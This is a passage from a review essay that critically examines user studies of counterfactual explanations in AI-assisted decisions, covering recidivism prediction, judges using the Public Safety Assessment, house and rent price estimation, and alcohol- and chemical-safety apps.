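$p$ is the participant's answer, $r$ is the model's score, and $b$ is the control group's average answer for the same defendant. Influence is the weight of advice with the control group's average in place of the person's own first estimate, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not collect. A participant who answers 6 where the control group averaged 4 might have answered 6 anyway, so influence is informative as an average over many people but is a poor measure of the score's effect on any one of them.

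The score had more influence on participants whose 30 defendants the model happened to predict well. This was true in all five groups that saw the score, including the one that got no explanations, so people did not need an explanation to adjust their reliance in this way.

### Better when the model was wrong

Despite these lower gains, diverse counterfactuals did help with defendants whom the model had misclassified, either as likely to reoffend when they didn't or the reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed these cases separately and found that participants shown diverse counterfactuals predicted significantly better than those shown only the score. No other explanation had this effect. Diverse counterfactuals were also the only condition in which participants' opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced.

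This looks like the improvement that Lee and Chew found among laypeople, but it does not show that participants could tell when the model was wrong. If the diverse group did better on the model's errors and no better overall, it must have done worse, or at least no better, on the cases the model got right. Moving every answer towards the middle would produce that pattern, even if participants noticed nothing about any defendant. Suppose the model gives a defendant 8 and a participant moves the answer to 6. If the defendant doesn't reoffend, the prediction score rises from 0.36 to 0.64. If he does, it falls from 0.96 to 0.84.

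Counterfactuals might well encourage hedging, because each describes a similar person on the other side of the threshold. One participant described doing almost exactly this, usually lowering the answer if "the person came close to the cutoff age". Ibrahim and colleagues see room for "human forgiveness" here, and the participant may have felt sympathy for a near miss. Lowering the answer could also be statistically sound. Their model combined many decision trees, and the output of such models can change abruptly at a particular age. If a score falls from 7 to 4 at the 25th birthday, an answer in between is sensible for someone who is 24. But if a defendant's score is already close to the threshold, it already reflects how close he is, and lowering the answer further counts that twice.

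The finding about perceived accuracy is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five tests in each of five groups, such as whether participants' confidence matched their performance and whether their view of the model's fairness matched its error rates. One test, whether influence rose with the model's accuracy, succeeded in every group. Of the remaining 20, two succeeded: perceived accuracy with diverse counterfactuals, and perceived fairness with complete attributions. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about one success in 20, so these results are weak evidence that counterfactuals reveal accuracy and attributions reveal fairness, though Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of explanation partly on this basis.

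Participants' comments show that the counterfactuals sometimes exposed a fault in the model. One participant noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score if he had had *more* juvenile misdemeanour charges, and concluded that the algorithm was "off base". A feature attribution would not have shown this so plainly. Others found the counterfactuals too far-fetched to use because they involved very high numbers of convictions, unrelated crimes or extreme differences in age. This happened because Ibrahim and colleagues had DiCE generate the examples at random instead of searching for the nearest ones. Another participant objected that the explanations told them "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why".

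Participants rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.21 out of 5 on average, but at 2.85 in the selective counterfactual group. Those who found the explanations more useful did not predict better.

### Lower scores for Black defendants

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured deviation, the amount by which a participant raised or lowered the model's score. In every group, participants' answers were lower relative to the model's scores for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 0.15 points on the 10-point scale when the score had no explanation and 0.59 points with diverse counterfactuals. The gaps for the other three explanations fell in between. Green and Chen, who devised these measures, had found the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment, and Ibrahim and colleagues had expected more of it.

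It is tempting to say that counterfactuals made people correct a racial bias. Some participants certainly meant to. One took it for granted that the algorithm would have absorbed "a degree of cultural and systemic racism" and lowered its scores for Black defendants accordingly. This participant had brought the suspicion to the experiment, however, and had not drawn it from an explanation. Another believed that the model had scored defendants differently when "the only difference was race". That was impossible, because two defendants with the same six inputs would have received the same score. (Explanations that disclose an AI's racial bias openly, like those that Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, gave to people deciding on parole, are a different matter.)

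The gap could also have arisen without participants considering race. The model probably gave Black defendants higher scores on average, since 72 per cent of participants saw a set of defendants in which its false positive rate was at least as high for Black people as for white people. Suppose the averages were 6 for Black defendants and 4 for white defendants, and participants hedged by moving every score a fifth of the way towards 5. The Black average would fall by 0.2 to 5.8 and the white average would rise by 0.2 to 4.2, a gap of 0.4 points between the two adjustments. If diverse counterfactuals led to more hedging, that hedging would widen the gap and also explain why they improved answers when the model was wrong.

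Whatever the cause, whether the lower scores were fairer depends on the standard of fairness. Imagine 200 Black defendants, of whom 100 reoffend, and 200 white defendants, of whom 60 do. A model flags 100 Black and 50 white defendants as high-risk, and 60 per cent of those flagged in each group reoffend, so a flag means the same for both groups. But the model wrongly flags 40 of the 100 Black defendants who don't reoffend (40 per cent) and only 20 of the 140 such white defendants (14 per cent). Lowering every Black defendant's score a little would move those just above the threshold below it and reduce the number of false alarms. But a Black defendant would then need a higher actual risk than a white one to be flagged. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on AI and judges, that when groups reoffend at different rates, a model cannot in general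 give flags the same meaning for each group and also wrongly flag the same share of those who don't reoffend.

The recorded reoffending rates may be inaccurate. Studies of risk scores usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that these records miss unreported crimes and vary with police resources. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that fits the arrest records overstates their risk, and lowering it makes it more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues' data cannot show whether arrests were biased in this way.

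Two of their other results are evidence against calling this a correction. They defined bias in participants' answers as the difference between the false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and no explanation reduced it significantly compared with the bare score. Influence also did not differ significantly by race. The racial difference in influence comes closer to measuring bias reversal than the racial difference in deviation does, because influence compares participants with people who had no AI, whereas deviation compares them only with the model.

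Ibrahim and colleagues also do not report a test of the difference between 0.59 and 0.15. Their test (p < 0.04) compared Black with white defendants, so it supports the claim that a racial gap existed, but not the claim that counterfactuals widened it. The two figures are the largest and smallest of five, and with roughly 90 people in each group, the extremes can differ a fair amount by chance. The gap was also larger with both kinds of attribution than with the score alone, so if explanations did widen it, the effect was not specific to counterfactuals.

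### Eight judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactuals in interviews with eight sitting state court judges. Four were from a Mountain state and four from a Southwestern state, and they had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many American courts consult. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age, pending charges and past failures to appear in court, to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a warning flag for violence. A local table converts these into a recommendation.

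The judges reviewed fictional defendants based on real cases from an Iowa county, thinking aloud over a video call. They first read the charge, the nine facts and the recommendation, which ranged from A (release without conditions) to F (no release), and made a decision. Then they saw the counterfactuals and could revise their decision.

These counterfactuals were simpler than those in the online experiment. Yacoby and colleagues had a computer try every change to a single fact and kept the ones that altered the recommendation. Changes that led to a milder recommendation appeared on the left, and those that led to a stricter one appeared on the right. For one defendant, the PSA recommended D, a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. With one recent failure to appear instead of two or more, the recommendation would have been B, a monthly phone call. With a pending charge, it would have been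 F.

This could show a judge how much the recommendation depended on a single entry in the file. If the defendant had a good excuse for the missed hearings, the judge could see what the PSA would have recommended with fewer of them. She might trust the recommendation less if a trivial change moved it by several steps.

None of the judges used the counterfactuals in this way. All eight at first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. One, looking at a counterfactual with one missed hearing instead of two, said "I see that he's only got one failure to appear". Another asked what the pending charge was for, though the defendant had none. Defendants with changes on both sides caused the most confusion, because the two sets of changes could not both be true. One judge reported being "at an impasse". The judges misread the changes even though all of them had completed a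 tutorial and answered comprehension questions about the format. In a real court, the same mistake could lead a judge to detain someone over a conviction they never had, which Yacoby and colleagues regard as a likely violation of due process.

After the first four interviews, the researchers suspected that their instructions were the problem. They gave the other four judges a live presentation with suggestions on how to use the counterfactuals, and asked them to explain the format back. These judges summarised it correctly but still made the same mistake when they reached the cases.

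After the interviewers cleared up the misunderstanding, the judges disregarded the counterfactuals. One asked the question that became the study's title. Another said that if the defendant was the same person as before, the decision would be the same. A third would not change anything either, but felt "even more firmly convinced I was right".

One judge could imagine exceptions. If changing one fact moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would ask questions about the PSA's "underlying math". At a hearing with lawyers present, the judge might also use a counterfactual to discount an old failure to appear by someone who had since turned their life around. But the same judge said that a large jump would raise the concern that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough", so doubt about a model does not necessarily lead to leniency.

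Yacoby and colleagues attribute the judges' reaction to their legal training. Lawyers routinely reason counterfactually about what someone did, for instance when they ask whether a victim would have been injured if the defendant had acted more carefully. The counterfactuals in the study instead concerned a past that the defendant could no longer change, and they were meant to reveal something about the PSA rather than about him.

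This account is plausible but incomplete, because lawyers also know counterfactuals that test the decision-maker. Yacoby and colleagues themselves mention that a court in a discrimination case may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if an employee had been of a different race. A counterfactual about the PSA has the same form, with the software in the manager's place. Judges might have understood it sooner if it had been presented as a test of the software instead of as an addition to a defendant's file.

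The judges also had little reason to study an explanation of advice they gave little weight. Several said they looked mainly at the charge and the defendant's record, and one claimed never to look at the PSA's recommendations in court. These statements are not fully reliable, since people tend to underestimate how much algorithms influence them. Some of the same judges also said they deferred to the PSA when its scores were extreme or when they wanted to be consistent.

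### How far the online results carry over to judges

Field data suggest that the PSA has a modest effect on judges' decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in four Utah counties, in which judges decided from paper files with or without a PSA report. Without the report, judges set cash bail in 52.7 per cent of all cases although the PSA would have recommended release. With the report, the figure was 46.1 per cent. Among only the cases in which the PSA favoured release, judges set cash bail about 80 per cent of the time without the report and 72 per cent with it. In an earlier trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges followed the PSA 70 per cent of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change how often they misjudged who would reoffend.

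An explanation can change a decision only if the decision-maker already gives the advice some weight. Online participants rate strangers from a few lines of text and have no routine of their own, so they are likely to rely on whatever else they are shown. Their reactions may therefore exaggerate how much counterfactuals would affect decisions in court. Judges may also react in different ways, not just less strongly. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared counterfactuals and three other types of explanation in two online tasks, predicting reoffending and identifying the main tree species in a forest area. The effects differed considerably between the tasks, which Wang and Yin attribute to how much people already knew about each subject. If ordinary familiarity with crime changes how people respond to explanations, 16 years of experience as a judge could change it more.

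But the interviews cannot show that counterfactuals have no effect on judges. The eight judges completed only about 35 cases in total. If counterfactuals changed one decision in 20, there would be a one in six chance of seeing no change in 35 cases. The judges' decisions were also a coarser measure. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants could shift their answer by one point on an 11-point scale, while a judge had to move a whole step, such as from monthly to fortnightly meetings. And the judges had already told researchers their decision aloud before they saw the counterfactuals, which makes changing one's mind awkward, whereas the online participants saw the explanation from the start and answered only once.

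Lee and Chew's therapists were also experts, yet they accepted fewer wrong outputs when they saw counterfactuals, so expertise alone does not explain the judges' indifference either. The therapists could use a statement about the angle of a shoulder to find where in the video to look again, but the judges had no video to check. The judges also believed that their office required them to decide only about the actual defendant, an obligation that therapists and online participants don't have.

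## House prices: single-value and interval counterfactuals

The counterfactuals in the stroke and pretrial experiments gave exact values, such as a shoulder abduction of 0.65 or one missed hearing instead of two. An exact value describes only one alternative case, so the reader cannot tell how far it could vary before the AI's output changed again. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges of values work better.

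They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate house prices with the help of an AI. The houses came from a synthetic dataset modelled on the Dutch market. The AI was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used ten features, including living area, garden size, year of construction and number of bathrooms. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The table gives an invented example of what each group might have read about a house with a living area of 125 square metres.

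| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The AI predicts a price of €400,000. |
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | Living area raised the prediction by €45,000, garden size raised it by €10,000, and year of construction lowered it by €15,000. |
| Single-value counterfactual | With a living area of 105 m², the AI would have predicted €350,000. |
| Interval counterfactual | With a living area between 85 and 105 m², the AI would have predicted €350,000 or less. |

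Real counterfactuals could change several features at once, and participants saw them as sentences, a table or a graphic. Every counterfactual described a cheaper house, because the software searched for changes that would lower the AI's price estimate by 50,000. It could not change the postcode, the energy efficiency or the monument status.

For the interval version, the software searched for a region of cheaper houses in which each range covered 10 per cent of the feature's spread in the data. If living areas varied by 200 square metres, the range would be 20 square metres wide, as in the example. Every house in the region has to meet the lower price, so the middle of the region is further from the actual house than the nearest single counterfactual. The interval group therefore saw a larger contrast as well as a range, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

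### Three blocks and two measures

In the first block, participants saw the features of 20 houses along with the AI's price and the explanation. They estimated each house's true price and then learned what it was.

In the second block, participants saw only the features of another 20 houses and guessed the true price and the AI's estimate. Afterwards they saw both prices and the explanation.

The third block had 30 houses and no feedback. For each house, participants saw the features and decided whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the AI. They saw neither the AI's price nor an explanation. For half of the houses, three of the ten features were also hidden. Participants started with a score of 100, which fell with every error, theirs or the AI's. A higher score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

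Röber and colleagues treated small errors in the first block as a sign of understanding and measured reliance by how often participants chose the AI in the third block. The table compares each group with the group that got no explanation.

| Explanation | Error in block 1 | Choosing the AI in block 3, all features visible |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | −0.097 (p = 0.163) | no significant difference |
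| Single-value counterfactual | −0.123 (p = 0.079) | no significant difference |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 (p < 0.05) | +3.989 in log-odds (p < 0.01) |

The error figures are roughly in standard deviations, after a transformation that made the errors more evenly distributed. An effect of 0.164 is small. If we picked a random estimate from the interval group and another from the group without explanations, the first would be closer to the true price about 55 per cent of the time.

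Only interval counterfactuals had a significant effect, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. Röber and colleagues therefore go too far when they call interval counterfactuals clearly superior to the other explanations in their abstract. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each comparison, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for single-value counterfactuals runs from about −0.26 to +0.01. An effect as large as that of interval counterfactuals is well within that range.

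### Understanding, or copying the AI's price

The first block is also a doubtful test of understanding, because participants could see the AI's price while they made their estimates. Suppose a house is worth 400,000, the AI predicts 420,000, and a participant would have guessed 480,000 on her own. If she moves halfway towards the AI's price, she answers 450,000 and is off by 50,000. If an explanation persuades her to move 80 per cent of the way, she answers 432,000 and is off by 32,000. Her error has shrunk by more than a third, although she has learned nothing about houses or the model.

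Röber and colleagues did not collect estimates before participants saw the AI's price, so they could not calculate the weight of advice and rule out copying. Results from the second block make copying a more likely explanation. In that block, participants could not see the AI's price, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they guessed either the true price or the AI's. If interval counterfactuals had taught people something general about the model, some of it should have carried over to the second block.

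The interval group may therefore have relied more on the AI in the first block as well as the third. This would make the two positive results less independent than they look.

### Was the extra reliance warranted?

Interval counterfactuals multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by $e^{3.989} \approx 54$, where 3.989 is the estimated coefficient. The effect in percentage points depends on how often a participant would otherwise have chosen the AI, which can differ between participants in the statistical model. Someone who would have chosen it for half of the houses would now choose it for 98 per cent. Someone who would have chosen it for one house in a thousand would now choose it for only 5 per cent, and someone already at 99 per cent could hardly change. If most participants almost always or almost never chose the AI, a coefficient this large can correspond to a moderate change in the group's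 average.

Relying more on the AI was probably better on average. On houses outside its training data, the AI had an R² of 0.77, so its squared errors totalled 23 per cent of those from always guessing the average price. Participants tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they left the task to the AI. This comparison isn't quite fair, since people chose which houses to estimate themselves and those may have been harder or easier than the rest, but it suggests that most would have gained by choosing the AI more often.

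That is still not evidence of appropriate reliance. Participants in the third block chose an estimator based on their experience with the first 40 houses. They did not see the price before choosing, so they could not reject a bad one. Röber and colleagues also used a single model throughout, and they acknowledge that testing whether the additional reliance was justified would require varying the AI's accuracy.

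The AI's quality may also help explain why this result differs from Lee and Chew's, whose participants accepted fewer wrong outputs when they saw counterfactuals. Their AI was wrong in five of eight cases, while Röber and colleagues' AI was mostly better than the participants. If counterfactuals helped people recognise an AI's quality, they would reduce reliance in the stroke experiment and increase it here. But two unrelated effects would produce the same pattern, such as confusion over joint angles in the stroke experiment and reassurance from a wide range of house sizes in this one.

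With three features hidden, the interval group no longer differed from the others. Participants in every group left more than half of these houses to the AI. Perhaps the missing information was enough to make them defer, so the earlier explanations had little further effect.

### Random advice about rents

Single-value counterfactuals did increase reliance in another experiment on prices, though only for some of the advice. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023), participants imagined subletting six apartments. For each apartment, they named a rent, saw an AI's recommendation and then chose a final rent. One group saw no explanation, another saw which features had supposedly mattered most, and a third saw counterfactuals. The researchers analysed data from 380 people after excluding 418 others who had finished the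 survey, mostly for failing control questions.

The software generated each recommendation by raising or lowering the participant's own first price by a random 10 to 20 per cent, rather than by using an AI's assessment of the apartment. This ensured that the advice differed from the first price, which is necessary to calculate the weight of advice.

When the advice was to raise the rent, the average weight of advice was 0.69 without an explanation, 0.68 with feature importance and 0.67 with counterfactuals. When the advice was to lower the rent, the averages were 0.69, 0.73 and 0.78, respectively. The only significant difference was between counterfactuals and no explanation when the advice was to lower the rent (p = 0.02). Scharowski and colleagues put this effect at about 4 percentage points, based on a regression coefficient of 0.04, but the averages differ by 9 points. The coefficient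 probably measures half the gap, as it would if the two groups were coded as −1 and +1.

They suggest loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A higher rent might scare off tenants, and the fear of having none could outweigh any explanation. Lowering the rent doesn't carry this risk, so an explanation can persuade people. But loss aversion should also have made people without explanations more reluctant to raise the rent than to lower it. Their weight of advice was 0.69 in both cases, and only the groups with explanations showed a difference.

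The result could also be due to chance, because Scharowski and colleagues split the data by direction after seeing the pattern, and counterfactuals had no significant effect across all six apartments (p = 0.19). Stated trust did not differ significantly either, at 5.01 out of 7 without an explanation, 4.95 with feature importance and 5.10 with counterfactuals.

If the effect is real, it is troubling, because the explanations were not faithful. They tied the recommendation to features of the apartment, although a random number had determined it. People who followed the advice more closely were moving towards a number that contained no information about the apartment. The apartments had no true price in the experiment, so nobody can calculate how much this hurt their accuracy.

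### Two generators in one game

The software that generates a counterfactual can matter as much as how an interface presents it. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) compared DiCE with their own generator, UFCE, using a version of the alien-feeding game from earlier work by Kuhl and colleagues. Players chose a diet of leaves from five plants within a budget. If the diet failed, two groups could press a help button to see a counterfactual, a diet that would have made the alien healthy. UFCE generated the counterfactuals for one group and DiCE for the other. A third group had no help button.

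Both generators let players restrict how many leaves of each plant a suggestion could contain. UFCE searched for the nearest healthy diet that changed one, two or three plants, and used statistical links between the plants to choose which plants to change. DiCE ran with its default settings, which reward variety as well as closeness.

Among the 70 players in the analysis, those given counterfactuals from UFCE scored highest, followed by those given counterfactuals from DiCE and then those without help. All three pairwise differences were significant, including the one between UFCE and DiCE (p = 0.022). Only plants 2, 4 and 5 affected the alien's health, but players with DiCE more often changed plants 1 and 3, which wasted part of their budget. The DiCE results alone would have understated how much counterfactuals could help in this game.

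Suffian and colleagues also report that UFCE produced significantly more reliance. This claim rests mainly on two survey questions. Players with UFCE agreed less with the statements that they had not used the suggestions (an average of 2.25 compared with 2.83) and that they did not feel safe relying on them (2.14 compared with 2.87). Both are self-reports and do not measure what players did with a suggestion. The two groups gave nearly the same answer when asked how often they had used the help button. Trust in the game's predictions did not differ between any of the groups.

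The scores are better evidence, but they come from a different kind of task. In the game, a valid counterfactual is a solution, so a player can win by copying it. For someone estimating the price of a house, a description of a cheaper house is useful only if it helps her judge the AI's price for the house she is estimating.

### Similar examples are not counterfactuals

A counterfactual can take the form of an example, and reviewers often group it with other examples, as Ud Din and colleagues did. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) shows the risk of doing so. In its experiment, 274 people tried to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about 7 of them. The examples were the two training images that the AI's network treated as most similar to each photograph.

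Because participants answered twice, Casolin and colleagues could use two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. RAIR measures how often participants corrected a wrong first answer after right advice, and RSR measures how often they kept a right first answer despite wrong advice.

| Shown with the AI's answer | RAIR | RSR | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
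| Feature attribution | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Similar images and attribution | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

People who saw similar images, with or without attributions, gave up right answers more often than people who saw no explanation (95 per cent confidence interval for the drop in RSR: 1.0 to 24.6 points). But with similar images alone, accuracy improved almost exactly as much as with no explanation, because people also corrected more of their own mistakes.

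Casolin and colleagues showed participants similar images but no counterfactual ones, so their result is not evidence that counterfactuals cause over-reliance. A similar image supports the AI's answer by showing another bird that looks like the one in question. A counterfactual image would show how the bird would have to differ for the AI to name another species.

Wang and Yin gave separate groups nearest neighbours, counterfactuals, two kinds of feature-based explanation or no explanation. In total, 782 participants predicted reoffending and 561 predicted forest type, each judging 32 cases before and after seeing the AI's prediction. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but example-based explanations did not. Counterfactuals did not make reliance more appropriate either. Wang and Yin think prior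 knowledge explains why the effects differed between the two tasks. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

### Whether counterfactual explanations are one treatment

Some counterfactuals explain how sure an AI is of its answer, rather than the answer itself. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) reports two user studies of such explanations, which tested individual examples and a graphic showing how confidence changes as one feature varies. The studies found that these explanations can improve understanding and trust. Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also emphasise the benefits of counterfactuals, but Röber and colleagues list the Silva experiment among those in which counterfactuals improved performance without raising trust.

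Averaging all these results into one "effect of counterfactual explanations" would give a number that depended mostly on which experiments had been run. The average would combine suggestions that solve a puzzle with descriptions of cheaper houses, and faithful explanations with invented ones. Results from single experiments also call for caution. Röber and colleagues find no significant effect of single-value counterfactuals, but their result covers only one generator, one target price and counterfactuals in one direction.

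The evidence that the format matters is weaker than it first appears. Scharowski and colleagues' result is about the direction of the advice, and Wang and Yin's is about the subject of the task, not the format. Only Suffian and colleagues found a significant difference between two kinds of counterfactual, but their experiment was small and used a task that suits counterfactuals unusually well.

Röber and colleagues' experiment was far too small to settle whether ranges reduce errors more than single values. The two effects differed by 0.041, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the groups were of similar size. If the true difference is 0.041, an experiment of the same design would need about 5,400 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

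## What people learn: predicting the AI and beliefs about causes

Researchers can test what people have learned about an AI by hiding its answers and asking people to predict them. Hiding the answers also prevents the copying that was possible in Röber and colleagues' first block of houses. People who have learned how a model works should predict its decisions on new cases better than people who haven't.

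Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, ran such a test with a simulated app called SafeLimit, which estimates whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app applies the Widmark equation, a common way to approximate blood alcohol, to five facts: units of alcohol drunk, time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the person drank on a full stomach.

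In the first phase, 127 participants judged 40 people as over or under the limit and learned the app's decision after each answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

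Over both phases, the counterfactual group correctly predicted the app's decision in 63.6 per cent of cases, the causal group in 61.4 per cent and the control group in 59.0 per cent. The difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant (p = 0.003), but it amounts to fewer than four extra right answers out of 80. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. No group did very well, given that half the people in the cases were over the limit and guessing would have been right about half the time.

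Participants' opinions differed more than their prediction scores. On scales that ran up to 40, satisfaction with the explanations averaged 27.8 with counterfactuals, 25.9 in the control group and 22.8 with causal explanations, and trust in the app averaged 26.2, 23.1 and 20.2, in the same order. Causal explanations were rated lowest on both scales, although the people who read them predicted the app about as well as anyone else. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation can make people feel better about an AI without giving them any insight into it. They cite an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated blood-sugar app. Rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative made participants feel that they understood the app better, but they predicted it no better and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

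### Rated more helpful, but no better for prediction

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) examined this split between opinion and performance in four experiments with 173 to 186 participants each. They reused SafeLimit and built a similar app on an unfamiliar topic, ChemSafe, which supposedly predicted whether a chemical was safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with different labels. For example, body weight became an "occupational exposure limit", and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC10 or EC50. The rule was equally complicated in both apps, but only SafeLimit let people draw on what they already knew.

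Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decision and either a counterfactual or a causal explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations. In two of the experiments they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two they imagined that the facts were about themselves and chose whether to drive, or whether to handle the chemical. Celar and Byrne also reversed the app's decisions and explanations in two experiments so that, for example, drinking less put a person over the limit.

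| Experiment | App's decisions | Task | Agreement with the app: alcohol / chemicals | Were counterfactuals rated more helpful than causal explanations? | Did they lead to more agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | predict the app | 66% / 56% | yes (p < 0.001) | no (p = 0.71) |
| 2 | correct | decide for oneself | 63% / 57% | slightly (p = 0.068) | yes (p ≈ 0.03) |
| 3a | reversed | predict the app | 42% / 52% | no (p = 0.89) | no (p = 0.69) |
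| 3b | reversed | decide for oneself | 43% / 53% | no clear difference (p = 0.06) | no (p = 0.36) |

The difference between how helpful people found the explanations and how well they predicted the app's decisions is clearest in the first experiment. The type of explanation accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in helpfulness ratings, leaving aside the effect of familiarity, yet the counterfactual group's predictions were no more accurate or confident than the causal group's. In the second and fourth experiments, the evidence for a preference was weaker and almost identical (F = 3.38 and F = 3.46), though Celar and Byrne report a slight preference in the second and none in the fourth.

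None of the four experiments had a group without explanations, so they cannot show how much people learned from either type. They may have learned very little. In the first experiment, people who had studied 16 chemicals got about 9 of the next 16 right, compared with 8 expected from guessing. The better results with alcohol may largely reflect what people already knew. Byrne, summing up this research in 2026, concludes that counterfactuals help people predict an AI better than no explanation does, but that causal explanations help just as much.

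When people made their own decisions, counterfactuals had an average advantage over causal explanations of about 3.5 percentage points, or roughly half a case out of 16. The counterfactual group agreed with the app about 15 points more often than the causal group when the app classified the person or chemical as safe, but about 8 points less often when it classified them as unsafe.

Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations work best when they mention a bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions one when the real outcome was good ("he would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation mentions one when the real outcome was bad. But participants saw no explanations while making these decisions, and both groups had earlier read about equal numbers of good and bad outcomes.

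A simpler explanation could also be that the counterfactual group was just bolder. Agreeing with the app about a safe case and disagreeing with it about an unsafe one both meant choosing to drive, or to handle the chemical, and the counterfactual group did both more often. Participants as a whole had been too cautious, since they agreed with the app less often about safe cases than about unsafe ones, so boldness alone would have improved accuracy. On the road, however, 8 extra unsafe decisions in 100 could easily outweigh 15 extra safe ones.

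With the reversed app, "accuracy" still meant agreement with the app, so a low figure reflected good judgement. People who knew something about alcohol agreed with the app only 42 or 43 per cent of the time. They relied on their own knowledge even when their task was to predict the app, although an app that is always wrong is perfectly predictable once people notice that it is. With chemicals, where people had no such knowledge, agreement stayed near 50 per cent.

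For the reversed explanations, whether the app was about alcohol or chemicals accounted for 34 and 40 per cent of the variation in helpfulness ratings, because participants found the absurd explanations about alcohol much less helpful than the equally arbitrary ones about chemicals. Whether an explanation was counterfactual or causal always mattered much less. Counterfactuals did not make the app's errors easier or harder to reject than causal explanations did. The stroke therapists and students in Lee and Chew's study did reject more errors with counterfactuals, but they could see the patient's video and the explanation when they decided, while these participants had to rely on memory.

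### Which counterfactuals teach best

The SafeLimit experiment also provides some evidence about which features people learn from most easily. It became the first study in a longer paper by Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024), *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*. A categorical feature, such as a full or empty stomach, has a few separate values, while a continuous one, such as weight, varies along a scale. Each question in the second phase drew attention to one feature. Participants did better in the second phase than in the first on questions about the categorical features (gender and stomach fullness), but no better on questions about the continuous ones (units, weight and drinking time).

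Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values a feature can take matters more than its type. In their materials, drinking time had 60 values, weight had 36, and gender and stomach fullness had two each. Accuracy in the second phase tended to fall as the number of values rose. This makes sense because a few examples are enough to show what a full stomach does, but someone who has seen cases at 60 and 90 kilograms still has to work out the effect of weighing 75.

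Software for generating counterfactuals usually treats categorical and numerical features alike. DiCE, for example, converts categories into numbers and then handles them like any other feature. Designers who want people to learn could make the search prefer categorical features, but the experiment supports this only indirectly. The control group also improved on gender and stomach fullness, so the result shows which features are easy to learn but doesn't show that counterfactuals about them teach better. Gender was the easiest feature to learn, but counterfactuals about it are useless as advice on how to get a different result.

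Several experiments on the form of counterfactuals used the alien-feeding game, known as the Alien Zoo. In *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) first showed that players who received counterfactuals did better than players who received no explanation, and rated the game as more usable.

A companion experiment, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), compared two ways of choosing a counterfactual. One group of players saw the closest diet that would have changed the result, while the other saw a plausible one, chosen from diets that resembled the model's data. Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals, although many designers favour plausible ones because the closest can describe a case that would rarely occur.

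The earlier lending example suggests why. For the refused applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 20,000, the closest counterfactual changes only the debt, to about 13,300. A plausible counterfactual might instead resemble a typical successful applicant, with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 10,000. This applicant is more realistic, but both figures have changed, so a reader cannot tell which change mattered or whether smaller changes would have been enough. The advantage of closeness may not extend to experts in a field, who might dismiss an unrealistic case that a player of an invented game has no reason to question.

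In this experiment, too, players' opinions of the explanations didn't match their performance. Nearly 90 per cent agreed that the explanations were understandable and well presented, but at the end both groups were still unsure which plants mattered. Some players probably found a good diet early and kept to it without working out why it worked.

The advantage of upward over downward counterfactuals in the same game may be due to "regulatory fit", Kuhl and colleagues' term for a match between the explanation and the goal of the task. Celar and Byrne suggest that downward counterfactuals may be especially useful for guiding decisions after a good outcome. Both ideas could be right if people who want to avoid harm, such as drivers who have been drinking, learn more from what would have gone wrong. Celar and Byrne's data cannot confirm this, because their experiments paired every good outcome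 with a downward counterfactual and every bad outcome with an upward one.

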